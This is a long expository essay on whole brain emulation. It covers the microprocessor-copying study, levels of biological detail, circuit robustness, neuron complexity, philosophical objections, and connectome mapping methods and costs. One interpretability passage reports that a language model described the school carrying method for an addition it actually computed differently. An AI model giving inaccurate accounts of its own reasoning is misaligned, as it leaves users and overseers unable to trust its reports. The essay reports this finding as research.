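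James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, photographed the surface of a chip, stripped it down to its lowest layer and photographed it again. They traced the shapes of all the layers from the two sets of pictures, then used simple rules about how the layers overlap to list every transistor and connection. They made eight errors in representing more than 20,000 components, and corrected each one as they went.

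A transistor in this chip works like a switch, in which the voltage at one terminal determines whether the other two are connected. By applying this rule to all 3,510 transistors, a program can work out the voltage on every wire. The same team also made a working copy of an almost identical chip from the Atari video game system. The copy ran three original games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

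Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used this copy to test the methods of neuroscience. Such methods are hard to judge on a brain because nobody knows the right answer, whereas textbooks explain how the chip works. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The circuit that adds them is built from simpler circuits called logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods would lead to an account like this.

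They had far better data than any neuroscientist. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of information per second, covering every wire and transistor, and they could change anything they liked. They tried several approaches:

- Wiring. Neuroscientists look for types of cell in a connectome, so Jonas and Kording considered an earlier analysis that had looked for types of transistor in part of the chip. It found several groups, including one that controlled three of the registers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected the circuits in which the transistors happened to be.
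- Damage. Neuroscientists study which abilities an animal loses when part of its brain is missing. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game.
- Responses. Some neurons fire more when an animal sees a particular thing. Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few matched it closely, although no transistor has the job of representing brightness.
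- Group activity. They measured how transistors switched together, averaged the activity in different areas of the chip, and used the timing of that activity to estimate which areas influenced others. Some results looked surprisingly like recordings from brains.
- Whole-chip patterns. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few common patterns. Some matched known signals, such as the clock that keeps the chip's operations in step, but the analysis did not reveal what the chip was computing.

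The damage test shows how easily such results can mislead. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and one game happens to need a particular job that the others do not. Someone who knew nothing about computers might think that the chip contained *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording concluded that none of the methods came close to the textbook account, and that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand the brain.

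The paper acknowledges that the study has limits. The damage test might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation instead of running a game, which uses many parts of the chip at once. The brains of large mammals also have regions that are much more specialised than the chip's, so some methods may work better on them. These limits leave open whether neuroscientists will eventually understand the brain, but the results do show that someone can have a perfect working copy of a system, with complete access to its insides, and still not learn how it works by the usual methods.

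The copying of the chip matters more for claim 3 than the analysis that followed. The chip's designers understood how it worked, but the people who copied it did not need to use that understanding. They relied on other kinds of knowledge, which are much harder to get for a brain.

| Knowledge | The chip | The brain |
|---|---|---|
| Component knowledge | One type of transistor, with three terminals and a predictable response | Hundreds of types of neuron, with partly random responses |
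| Translation rules | Simple geometry turns pictures into a circuit | Images leave out many of the molecules that affect how a neuron responds |
| Guiding theory | The chip's instructions were common knowledge, and a game either runs or fails | Nobody knows which details matter, and there is no agreed test of a complete copy |
| Whole-system understanding | Available, but not part of the copying method | Not available |

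The chip shows that it is possible to copy an information-processing system without knowing how the whole system works. This may not be true of the brain, because the parts of a natural system may be harder to describe. Jonas and Kording stress that each transistor's behaviour was already known, and that current methods cannot recover the equivalent facts for each neuron. The example suggests that if researchers learned those facts, they could copy the brain without first explaining thought.

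### Building AI without understanding it

AI developers already build systems they do not fully understand. The programmers of a large language model know the rules by which its artificial neurons work and learn, but they do not decide what each connection will do. When training ends, they cannot look at the model's billions of numbers and see how it writes a poem or solves an equation.

Alan Turing anticipated this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He wrote that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it but could still predict some of its behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every step.

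Training avoids the need for understanding by correcting the connections automatically, so nobody has to know in advance what they should be. Copying avoids it by measuring the connections, but any errors in the measurements remain until someone notices them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe new software that combines the two methods by adjusting the unknown numbers in a brain model until its activity fits recordings from a real brain. The modeller then needs to know less about the components at the start, but needs more recordings. The fitted model may also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons, like the model of neuron D with the wrong weights.

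Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. Researchers can examine every connection, record all the activity and repeat an experiment exactly, much as Jonas and Kording could with the chip. They have had some clear successes with small networks. In 2023, for example, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did the kind of addition people use on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Without being programmed to, the network had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotating around a circle.

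Explanations of large models are more limited. Researchers can find patterns of activity linked to particular concepts and change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. They can also trace parts of a calculation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, found that when one of its language models added 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers said their technique gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model did.

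These methods go further than the ones that failed on the chip, but in 2026 nobody can use them to fully explain how a leading language model produces its answers, and nobody can rule out every kind of unwanted behaviour by inspecting such a model. An emulated brain would be just as open to inspection, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect that experiments on one would help scientists understand the original. Scientists might need that understanding to improve the copy, even if they had built it without any.

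## How much biological detail would a faithful copy need?

Researchers who want to copy a brain from its parts have to decide whether those parts are brain regions, neurons, proteins or atoms. A model that is too coarse could include every neuron and still not behave like a brain, but if researchers choose too fine a level, they may never finish measuring the brain.

### Eleven levels of detail

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of emulation, adapted from a hierarchy that John Fiala presented at an Oxford workshop the year before. Each level from 4 to 10 includes what the previous one does and adds more detail.

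| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and how the mind processes it, as in early AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, with the connections typical of the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of each synapse |
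| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and currents in the parts of each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of the cell's chemistry |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those structures are inside the cell |
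| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll, the experts at the workshop leaned towards levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about abstract models. Another two thought the first emulations might need details from level 8 or 9, although later ones could mostly work at level 4 or 5. Fiala considered level 4 the minimum for capturing the differences between individual brains, but thought a model would probably need level 6 or deeper to include everything that ion channels, proteins and unreliable synapses contribute to the brain's computations. The poll is weak evidence because it covered a small group of people who had come to discuss emulation.

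### When a model can leave out detail

Leaving out detail is safe if there is scale separation, the condition under which a simpler summary can replace fine detail without changing behaviour at larger scales. Let x and y be two complete states of a brain, and let c(x) be the summary of x that a model keeps, such as which neurons are firing. As before, f is the rule that turns the present state and the input I into the next state. Scale separation means that:

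if c(x) = c(y), then c(f(I, x)) ≈ c(f(I, y))

Two brains with the same summary and the same input will have nearly the same summary a moment later, however much their details differ.

Computer logic meets this condition. In one common family of chips, a circuit treats any input above 2 volts as a 1 and outputs at least 2.4 volts for a 1. Inputs of 2.1 and 3 volts therefore have the same effect, and each circuit cleans up the signal before passing it on. An emulator for the chip can track the 1s and 0s and ignore the exact voltages.

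Turbulence does not meet the condition because no gap separates its large and small scales. In a fast river, large swirls break up into smaller ones, and small movements can later change the large ones. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, nobody can therefore predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small-scale flow too. Engineers use simplified models to estimate averages, such as the drag on a ship, but these models cannot follow every swirl in a particular river.

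Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy of the brain would need. Suppose two neurons have fired at the same times so far, but one is about to fire again because it contains more of some chemical. A model that records only spikes would make the same prediction for both. Adding the chemical's concentration fixes this, unless the effect also depends on where the chemical is in the cell, in which case the model needs its location too.

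Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is feasible only if this process stops somewhere. Otherwise, two brains with the same summary could always go on to do different things because of some detail the model left out, and the model could only be a simulation. In theory, researchers could still model every particle, but no realistic computer could run the result.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several levels at which a model might stop adding detail. It might replace the chemistry inside a synapse with a simple rule for how the synapse affects signals, or the positions of a substance's molecules with its concentration. They think it less likely that a model could replace individual neurons with small columns of cortex. One reason for doubt is that experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron. A model that kept only group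 averages could miss such an effect. The experiment does not show that anything smaller than a neuron matters, because a model with individual neurons could include the effect.

### Similar rhythms from different circuits

A small cluster of neurons controls some of the muscles in a lobster's stomach. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire in bursts, one after another. Biologists know how these neurons connect, so the circuit is useful for studying how much of a circuit's behavior can't be determined from its wiring alone.

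Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, built a computer model with one neuron of each kind and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths and each neuron five or six possible versions with different ion channels, then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. To judge the results, they measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as how long each burst lasted, in 99 lobsters.

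About 20% of the model circuits produced bursts in the right order, and 2.2% of all the circuits (452,516) were also within the normal range on all 15 features. These successful circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a normal rhythm with suitable synapses. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh was weak in nearly every successful circuit, as it is in real lobsters.

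The experiment also shows that wiring alone does not determine behaviour. When the team kept the strength of every synapse the same and changed only the neurons, some circuits produced a normal rhythm. In others, the bursts came in the wrong order, or one neuron fired continuously while the rest stayed silent. Even a perfect map of the synapses and their strengths would not have been enough to predict how a circuit would behave.

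The results are partly encouraging for anyone trying to copy a brain. Many different circuits work, so a copy may not need to get every value exactly right. But almost 98% of the combinations failed, so the values still have to suit one another.

This makes it risky to combine measurements from different animals. Suppose a circuit works when two of its strengths multiply to 12. One animal has strengths of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. The averages are 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so a model built from them fails even though both animals are healthy.

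The study's model left out two types of cell and treated each neuron as a single compartment with no shape. It identified circuits that could work without establishing which ones lobsters have. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle how much real circuits vary. Prinz and her colleagues noted that a real circuit has to keep working when various chemicals change its neurons and synapses, which might rule out many of the successful combinations. But the basic finding has come up again in a different kind of model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of simpler circuits with similar pyloric rhythms, in which 7 of the 15 adjustable numbers varied over more than 94% of their permitted range.

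*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025), a follow-up from Marder's laboratory, examined which errors do the most damage. A conductance measures how easily current flows, either through one type of ion channel in a neuron or through a synapse. The team made 100 models that had very different conductances but all produced normal rhythms. They then changed either the neurons' or the synapses' conductances by random amounts, up to a chosen limit, and checked whether the rhythm survived, repeating this 1,000 times for each limit.

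All 100 models were more sensitive to changes in the neurons than to changes in the synapses. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the team changed 27 conductances in the neurons at once but only seven at the synapses. A circuit that generates a steady rhythm may also depend more on its neurons' properties than one that recognises faces does. Still, the result complicates any plan to work from a wiring map, since an electron microscope shows synapses well but reveals little about ion channels.

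### How complicated is one neuron?

Many large brain models use point neurons, which have no spatial shape. A point neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, much like the units McCulloch and Pitts described. A real neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, branches that can process signals before they reach the cell body.

This gives real neurons abilities that a single threshold unit lacks. One example is "exclusive or", which means switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ would have to meet these conditions:

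- With no input it stays off, so θ > 0.
- With only the first input it switches on, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- With only the second input it switches on, so w₂ ≥ θ.
- With both inputs it stays off, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

The second and third conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the last condition cannot hold. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, experiments have found that some dendrites can solve this problem. Their electrical pulses are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and smaller when the input is stronger, so a dendrite can respond to either input alone but not to both together.

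Researchers have tried to measure a neuron's complexity by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. In 2003, Poirazi and Mel found that a network needed at least two layers to predict how strongly a pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, responds to its inputs. One layer represented the dendrites and the other the cell body. In 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues trained deep networks, which have many layers, to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed neuron model moment by moment instead of just its average firing rate.

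Human neurons seem to be harder to imitate than rat neurons. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks with 128 units per layer predicted the behaviour of a human neuron model less accurately than that of a rat neuron model, no matter how many layers the networks had. The paper attributes this to the human cells' larger, more elaborate dendrites and to some of their receptors, which respond more sharply as the input grows.

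The size of the network is only an upper limit on the neuron's complexity. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) notes that a smaller network might do equally well if training could find it. The networks also needed far less computing than the detailed models they imitated. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses using artificial networks in this way to speed up large simulations.

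These results count against point neurons but in favour of scale separation. If a network can reproduce the timing of a neuron's firing, then a model of the whole brain may not need to track every current inside the cell. But the networks imitated computer models of neurons, so they may lack whatever those models left out. They also learned a fixed relationship between input and output, whereas a real neuron's responses change as the animal learns.

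Even a point neuron may be good enough for some purposes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a model of the part of a mouse's cortex that first processes images. The model had 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of them modeled in detail, with realistic shapes. When its builders replaced all the detailed neurons with point neurons, the results were consistent with the detailed version's. A neuron can thus have complexities that don't affect the network's activity, at least in the ways the researchers checked.

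### Chemicals and other cells

Neurons communicate through more than the synapses on a wiring map. Chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how neurons respond to other signals. Neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules, can do the same. Some of these substances spread through the surrounding fluid and act on cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them, so the map may miss the connection. Neurons can also pass current directly to each other through channels called gap junctions, which many wiring maps leave out.

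In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum cites a review finding that every neuron and synapse in the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* was subject to neuromodulation. Neuromodulators are chemicals that can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or switch an entire circuit on or off. The lobster's pyloric circuit produces different rhythms when biologists apply different modulators, although its wiring stays the same.

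Researchers have trouble including neuromodulation in brain models because they can rarely observe it, and most models leave it out. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of signalling chemicals known in the most studied animals, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Glial cells raise a similar problem. Some of these non-neuronal cells wrap axons in insulation that makes spikes travel faster, and others clear neurotransmitters from synapses. An emulation might not have to model each glial cell. If glia always removed a neurotransmitter at the same rate, the modeller could include that rate in the rule for the synapse and ignore the cells. But if the rate depended on what the animal had been doing for the past hour, the model would have to track that activity. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the importance of glia, neuromodulators and gap junctions poorly understood.

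### Can researchers recover the missing detail?

Researchers may be able to infer some properties that an image does not show directly from features that are visible. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, partly because they have room for more receptors, so researchers with a wiring map could use each synapse's size to make a first estimate of its strength. Size is much less useful for estimating how easily the receiving neuron fires, and the pyloric models were more sensitive to that property than to synapse strength.

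Recordings of activity can help with that, and a wiring map makes each recording more informative. Suppose the map shows that neuron A sends signals to neuron B. Each neuron multiplies its input by an unknown number, a for A and b for B, so an input of 1 to A produces an output of a × b from B. If researchers record only B and measure an output of 6, a and b could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6. If they also record A and measure an output of 2, they know that a is 2 and b is 3. Without the recording of A, their model could have the same problem as the models of neuron D, which fitted the data but gave different predictions for new situations.

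Many neurons in a large network influence each other, so recording one can also reveal something about its neighbours. Researchers might therefore be able to work out a model without recording every cell. Nobody knows how far this would work in a human brain, since there is no complete wiring map of one and no recordings from more than a tiny part of it.

The quality of these measurements may limit a copy more than the number of neurons in the model does. University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale", which ranks how faithful a model can be by how fine and complete the available measurements are and whether researchers can update them. By this standard, a model with 86 billion neurons and guessed connections could be less faithful than a model of a worm.

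### Does the copy have to remember anything?

The amount of detail needed also depends on whether the copy must reproduce a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns as people in general do, from an individual emulation, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Someone who hopes to survive as a copy needs an individual emulation, while a species generic one is enough for human-level AI, though a copy of an educated adult would need less teaching.

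Long-term memories do not depend on uninterrupted electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients who recover can still remember their earlier lives. The memories must survive in the brain's physical structure, so copying them from preserved tissue is more plausible. But we can't tell from this which parts of the structure hold them.

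Most neuroscientists who study learning have focused on changes in synapse strength. If those changes store nearly everything, a good enough map of synapses and their strengths would contain a person's memories. Fournier and colleagues warn that this focus has led researchers to underestimate the role of neurons' own currents. If learning also changes how easily a neuron fires, a map of the synapses would leave out part of the memory, and the model would need details from level 5.

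A copy with the right synapses but no rules for changing them might remember its childhood but be unable to form lasting new memories. Current language models have a similar weakness. The rules for learning may be harder to copy than the memories, because a preserved brain shows the state of its synapses at one moment, not how they change.

### Mandelbaum's objection

Mandelbaum argues that a copy based on the connectome would leave out much of what matters about a mind. Drugs can quickly make people sleepy, calm or excited, or make them hallucinate, probably without changing the connections between their neurons. Hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour but don't appear in the connectome. He concludes that at least some psychological properties depend on details below the level of the connectome.

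How much of the mind this includes depends partly on what makes a mental state conscious. Mandelbaum considers three theories:

- In the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has another thought about it.
- In the global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech.
- In the biological theory, consciousness depends on the particular electrical and chemical machinery of the brain.

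An emulation could be conscious if either of the first two theories is true, because both define consciousness by what a mental state does. If the biological theory is true, an emulation might not be conscious, as Anil Seth also suspects.

Ned Block supports the biological theory with an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a signal then indicates which row to report, they can name three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. Without the signal, they can name only three or four letters in total. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve letters but can report only a few, so being conscious of something can't be the same as having it available to report. Other philosophers dispute this interpretation. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

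He then extends the argument from consciousness to motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If an emulation had no feelings, it might have no desires, and so no reason to do anything. A billion copies of a human intellect would be of little use if none of them wanted to solve a problem. The emulation might not even have beliefs, because many philosophers think a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to cause action.

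The effects of drugs and hormones are a good objection to copying only the connectome, but Sandberg and Bostrom propose copying more than that. Their workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. A level 5 model includes the state of the brain's modulation, and a level 6 model adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters. Such a model could represent a drug by changing how easily certain channels open or how long a neurotransmitter stays at a synapse. Mandelbaum calls this kind of view "subneural functionalism" and says it makes emulation much harder because it requires more information. He is right that it adds work, but recording the concentrations of some chemicals still requires far less information than copying every molecule.

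A more serious problem with the argument about motivation is that an accurate emulation will act as if it were motivated whether or not the feeling of wanting something affects when neurons fire. If the feeling does affect firing, a model has to include whatever physical process has that effect, and a model that gets the firing right will look for food or work on a problem just as the original would. If it doesn't, an emulation without the feeling will behave the same way as one that has it. This reply assumes that only physical processes make neurons fire, but Mandelbaum assumes that too for the sake of argument.

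An emulation that left out dopamine might well do nothing, but researchers could discover this modeling mistake by watching how the emulation behaved. They would find it harder to check whether an emulation that behaved normally had feelings, though the answer would not affect how well it did intellectual work.

### A minimum standard

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says there is no official list of the components that an emulation must include. He and the other members of the 2025 project did propose a minimum that separates an emulation from a simulation. As their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, puts it, a "minimal brain emulation" has to meet five criteria:

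- It includes approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- It relies on an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least as detailed as point neurons.
- It runs at a time resolution fine enough to capture spikes.

The project's threshold for "all" is 90% of the neurons in the full report, but 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume in the summary.

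These criteria are close to level 4 of the 2008 roadmap. The summary's list does not include neuromodulation or learning, so a model could qualify as a minimal brain emulation even if it could not learn or respond to hormones. Schons would also require some non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and connections that change with activity. No existing model has all of these.

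## How would a human brain be mapped, and what would that cost?

A minimal brain emulation needs an accurate connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, that covers nearly every neuron. Making one is hard mainly because nerve fibres can be both very thin and very long. The thinnest are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the longest run from the brain to the lower spine. The map has to show the finest details without losing track of any fibre.

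### Preserving, slicing and imaging

Mapping destroys the brain. As the animal dies, researchers pump chemicals through its brain to hold the structure in place, then remove the brain. For electron microscopy, they stain the tissue with heavy metals that make cell membranes visible and cut it into slices, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick. A cube of tissue one millimetre across yields at least 10,000 slices.

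Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Researchers therefore use electron microscopes, which form images with a beam of electrons instead of light. Some send the beam through thin slices of tissue. Others image the surface of a block of tissue, shave off a thin layer and image the new surface. Both methods produce a stack of images made of voxels, which are three-dimensional pixels. To see synapses properly, researchers usually need voxels 10 to 20 nanometres across.

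The number of voxels is the volume of the brain divided by the volume of one voxel:

number of voxels = V / s³

A mouse's brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so it contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels that are each 10 nanometres wide. The fastest electron microscopes use 91 beams at once and, allowing for interruptions, image up to 200 million voxels per second. Twenty of these microscopes would need about four years to image one mouse brain. A human brain is 2,000 to 2,800 times larger, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging one within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

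The images leave out most of the molecules that affect how neurons respond, and they can miss gap junctions, which are only about 2 nanometres wide.

### Expanding the tissue

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that finer details become visible. Researchers embed a thin slice in a gel that swells in water and pulls the contents of the tissue apart evenly. If the slice grows 20-fold in every direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 400 nanometres apart, and an ordinary light microscope can tell them apart.

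In 2025, a team used this approach, in a method called LICONN, to trace neurons in mouse tissue about as accurately as electron microscopy allows. A standard microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so a full cubic millimetre would take about nine months at that speed. Zanichelli and colleagues think faster light microscopes could make the method competitive, because imaging, not tissue preparation, is the slow step.

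One problem with expansion is that a slice that grows 24-fold in each direction takes up about 14,000 (24³) times as much space. Schons calculates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a human brain expanded this much would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

### Tracing neurons and correcting errors

Software aligns the images, then works out which voxels belong to the same neuron. International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* describes how researchers at Google did this for a male fly. They had cut the tissue into blocks, which left small gaps. One AI model filled the gaps so the tissue looked continuous, and another traced each neuron through the space inside its membrane.

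The software makes two kinds of mistake. It can split one neuron into several pieces, or merge pieces of different neurons. Even a very low error rate causes trouble over long distances. If the chance of an error is p in each image, the chance of following a fibre through n images without one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.001% and each image covers 20 nanometres of depth. A fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images, and the software has about a 61% chance of following it correctly. For a fibre one centimetre long, the chance is below 1%.

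People therefore check the results, a step called proofreading. According to Schons, proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Mineault (2026) puts the proofreading of the first complete adult fly brain at 33 person-years in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.

Google's AI tool PATHFINDER could greatly reduce this work. It generates many ways of joining the fragments, and a second model evaluates whether the resulting shapes look like real neurons. Schons puts its speed at 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour of human work, compared with about 800 for earlier methods. (A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre.) At that speed, one cubic millimetre would take about 15,000 hours instead of 1.25 million. This 84-fold improvement comes from a preprint that used high-quality images, and PATHFINDER may do less well on other data.

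### Labels and barcodes

Expansion microscopy also lets researchers attach glowing antibodies to particular proteins. The LICONN team used them to mark both sides of synapses, distinguish synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it, and find gap junctions. Such labels could supply some of the translation rules that a model needs. But researchers have to choose the proteins in advance, and have so far labeled only about 20 in the same tissue. As of October 2025, Schons knew of no complete connectome with molecular labels.

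Labelling neurons can also help with tracing them. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to give each neuron a random combination of 20 proteins that serves as a barcode. If two fragments on either side of a damaged slice have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, so they can be matched without following the fibre through every image.

If each of n proteins is either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ possible barcodes, or about a million for 20 proteins and 34 million for 25. With 25 proteins, about 2,500 neurons in a human brain would share each barcode. Most of them would be too far apart to be confused with one another. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million neurons, roughly one in 8,000, would have a synapse with a neuron that has the same barcode.

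Getting the barcodes into the neurons is the harder problem. A virus injected into the bloodstream currently reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells. The brain also has to be alive for this to work, so barcoding a human brain would require genetically modifying a living person's neurons.

### What researchers have mapped so far

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, was published in 1986. The biologist Gerry Rubin, a student in the same laboratory, recalls that the team bought a giant computer for the job and took about two years to realise it was not powerful enough. They printed the images and traced the neurons with coloured pens instead. The project took 15 years and combined images from several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms.

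Fruit flies came next. In October 2024, FlyWire, a consortium of scientists and proofreaders, published a map of the complete brain of an adult female, with 139,255 neurons. In June 2026, a team led by Harvard and Princeton added the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which connects the brain to the legs and wings. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* puts the total at about 160,000 neurons.

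Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory in Virginia, released their map of a male fly in 2025 and published it in September 2026. The map covers the whole central nervous system of a single animal, according to Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*. It contains 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The work took about four years, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. A comparison with the female map found 289 neurons that only the male had and 71 that only the female had. With so few maps, researchers can't yet tell how much individual flies of the same sex differ.

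No one has yet mapped a vertebrate's complete connectome. Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons. In September 2026, researchers were still building its connectome, according to the article *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*.

Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammalian brains. The largest from a mouse, as of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people had fully proofread only about 1,700 of the neurons. Projects under way aim to map ten cubic millimetres.

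The largest human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. It measures 1.05 cubic millimetres and contains about 16,000 neurons, along with other cells. The first release included 104 cells that people had proofread. Zanichelli and colleagues give the sample's share of the brain as 0.00007% in some places and 0.000001% in another. A human brain has a volume of 1 million to 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so the correct figure is between 0.000075% and 0.000105%, or about one part in a million. The smaller figure is about a hundred times too low, perhaps because someone wrote the fraction 0.000001 as a percentage.

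An international collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image an entire human brain using powerful X-rays. At one cubic millimetre per minute, imaging a brain of average size would take a little over two years. But the images will have a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is enough to show where cells are and where long fibres go, but not to show individual synapses.

### The cost of a mouse connectome

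Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100. Schons gives $214 per neuron for the fly but often about $1,000 for rodents, whose neurons are larger and more complicated. The cost per neuron has therefore fallen greatly, but mostly for small animals.

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and make up more than 95% of the total. Such estimates are very uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at "upwards of $1 billion".

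In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons argues that a mouse connectome is now possible in about five years for $100 million. His estimate relies on expansion microscopy to make imaging cheaper, E11 Bio's barcodes to make tracing easier and PATHFINDER to speed up proofreading. Researchers have already imaged whole mouse brains with expansion microscopy, but at lower resolution than electron microscopes provide. None of the three advances has yet produced a connectome of a whole mouse brain.

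PATHFINDER alone would probably not be enough to meet the $100 million target. At 67,200 cubic microns per hour, a mouse's brain would take 7.4 million hours to proofread. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that proofreaders earn $10 an hour, so this would cost $74 million. At the $50 an hour that Schons uses elsewhere, it would cost about $370 million. The target therefore depends on barcodes that work throughout the brain or on software that needs even less proofreading.

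Schons's target may also depend on mapping more than one mouse. In his guide, he estimates that the first connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million, partly because of the equipment, and each later one $50 million to $75 million. Four mice would then cost an average of about $110 million each, so his target looks plausible as an average but optimistic for the first brain.

### The cost of a human connectome

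One way to estimate the cost of mapping a human brain is to multiply the price per neuron by its 86 billion neurons. At the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, the total is $8.6 trillion. Schons's target for the mouse works out to $1.43 per neuron, which would lower the total to about $123 billion.

Another way to estimate the cost is to compare quantities of data. Imaging a mouse's brain with voxels 10 nanometres across, at two bytes per voxel, produces about 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes). A human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. If the cost rose in proportion, Schons's $100 million for a mouse would become $200 billion to $280 billion for a human.

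The second estimate is about twice the first because human neurons are more spread out than mouse neurons. A mouse's brain has about 140,000 neurons per cubic millimetre and a human brain about 72,000, so there is roughly twice as much tissue to image per neuron in a human brain.

Both methods are rough because they assume the entire cost scales with one quantity. The cost of imaging and storage depends mainly on volume, while the cost of proofreading depends on the number of neurons, their length and how often they branch. The $8.6 trillion figure assumes that a human neuron is as easy to trace as a fish's. The lower figures start from a target that nobody has met, and they include savings from barcodes that researchers may never be able to use in people.

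Prices could also keep falling. At 10 cents per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 billion, close to the roughly $10 billion that Schons gives for the Human Genome Project and the James Webb Space Telescope. The price would have to halve ten times to fall from $100 to 10 cents. That would take 20 years if it halved every two years, but that rate isn't guaranteed.

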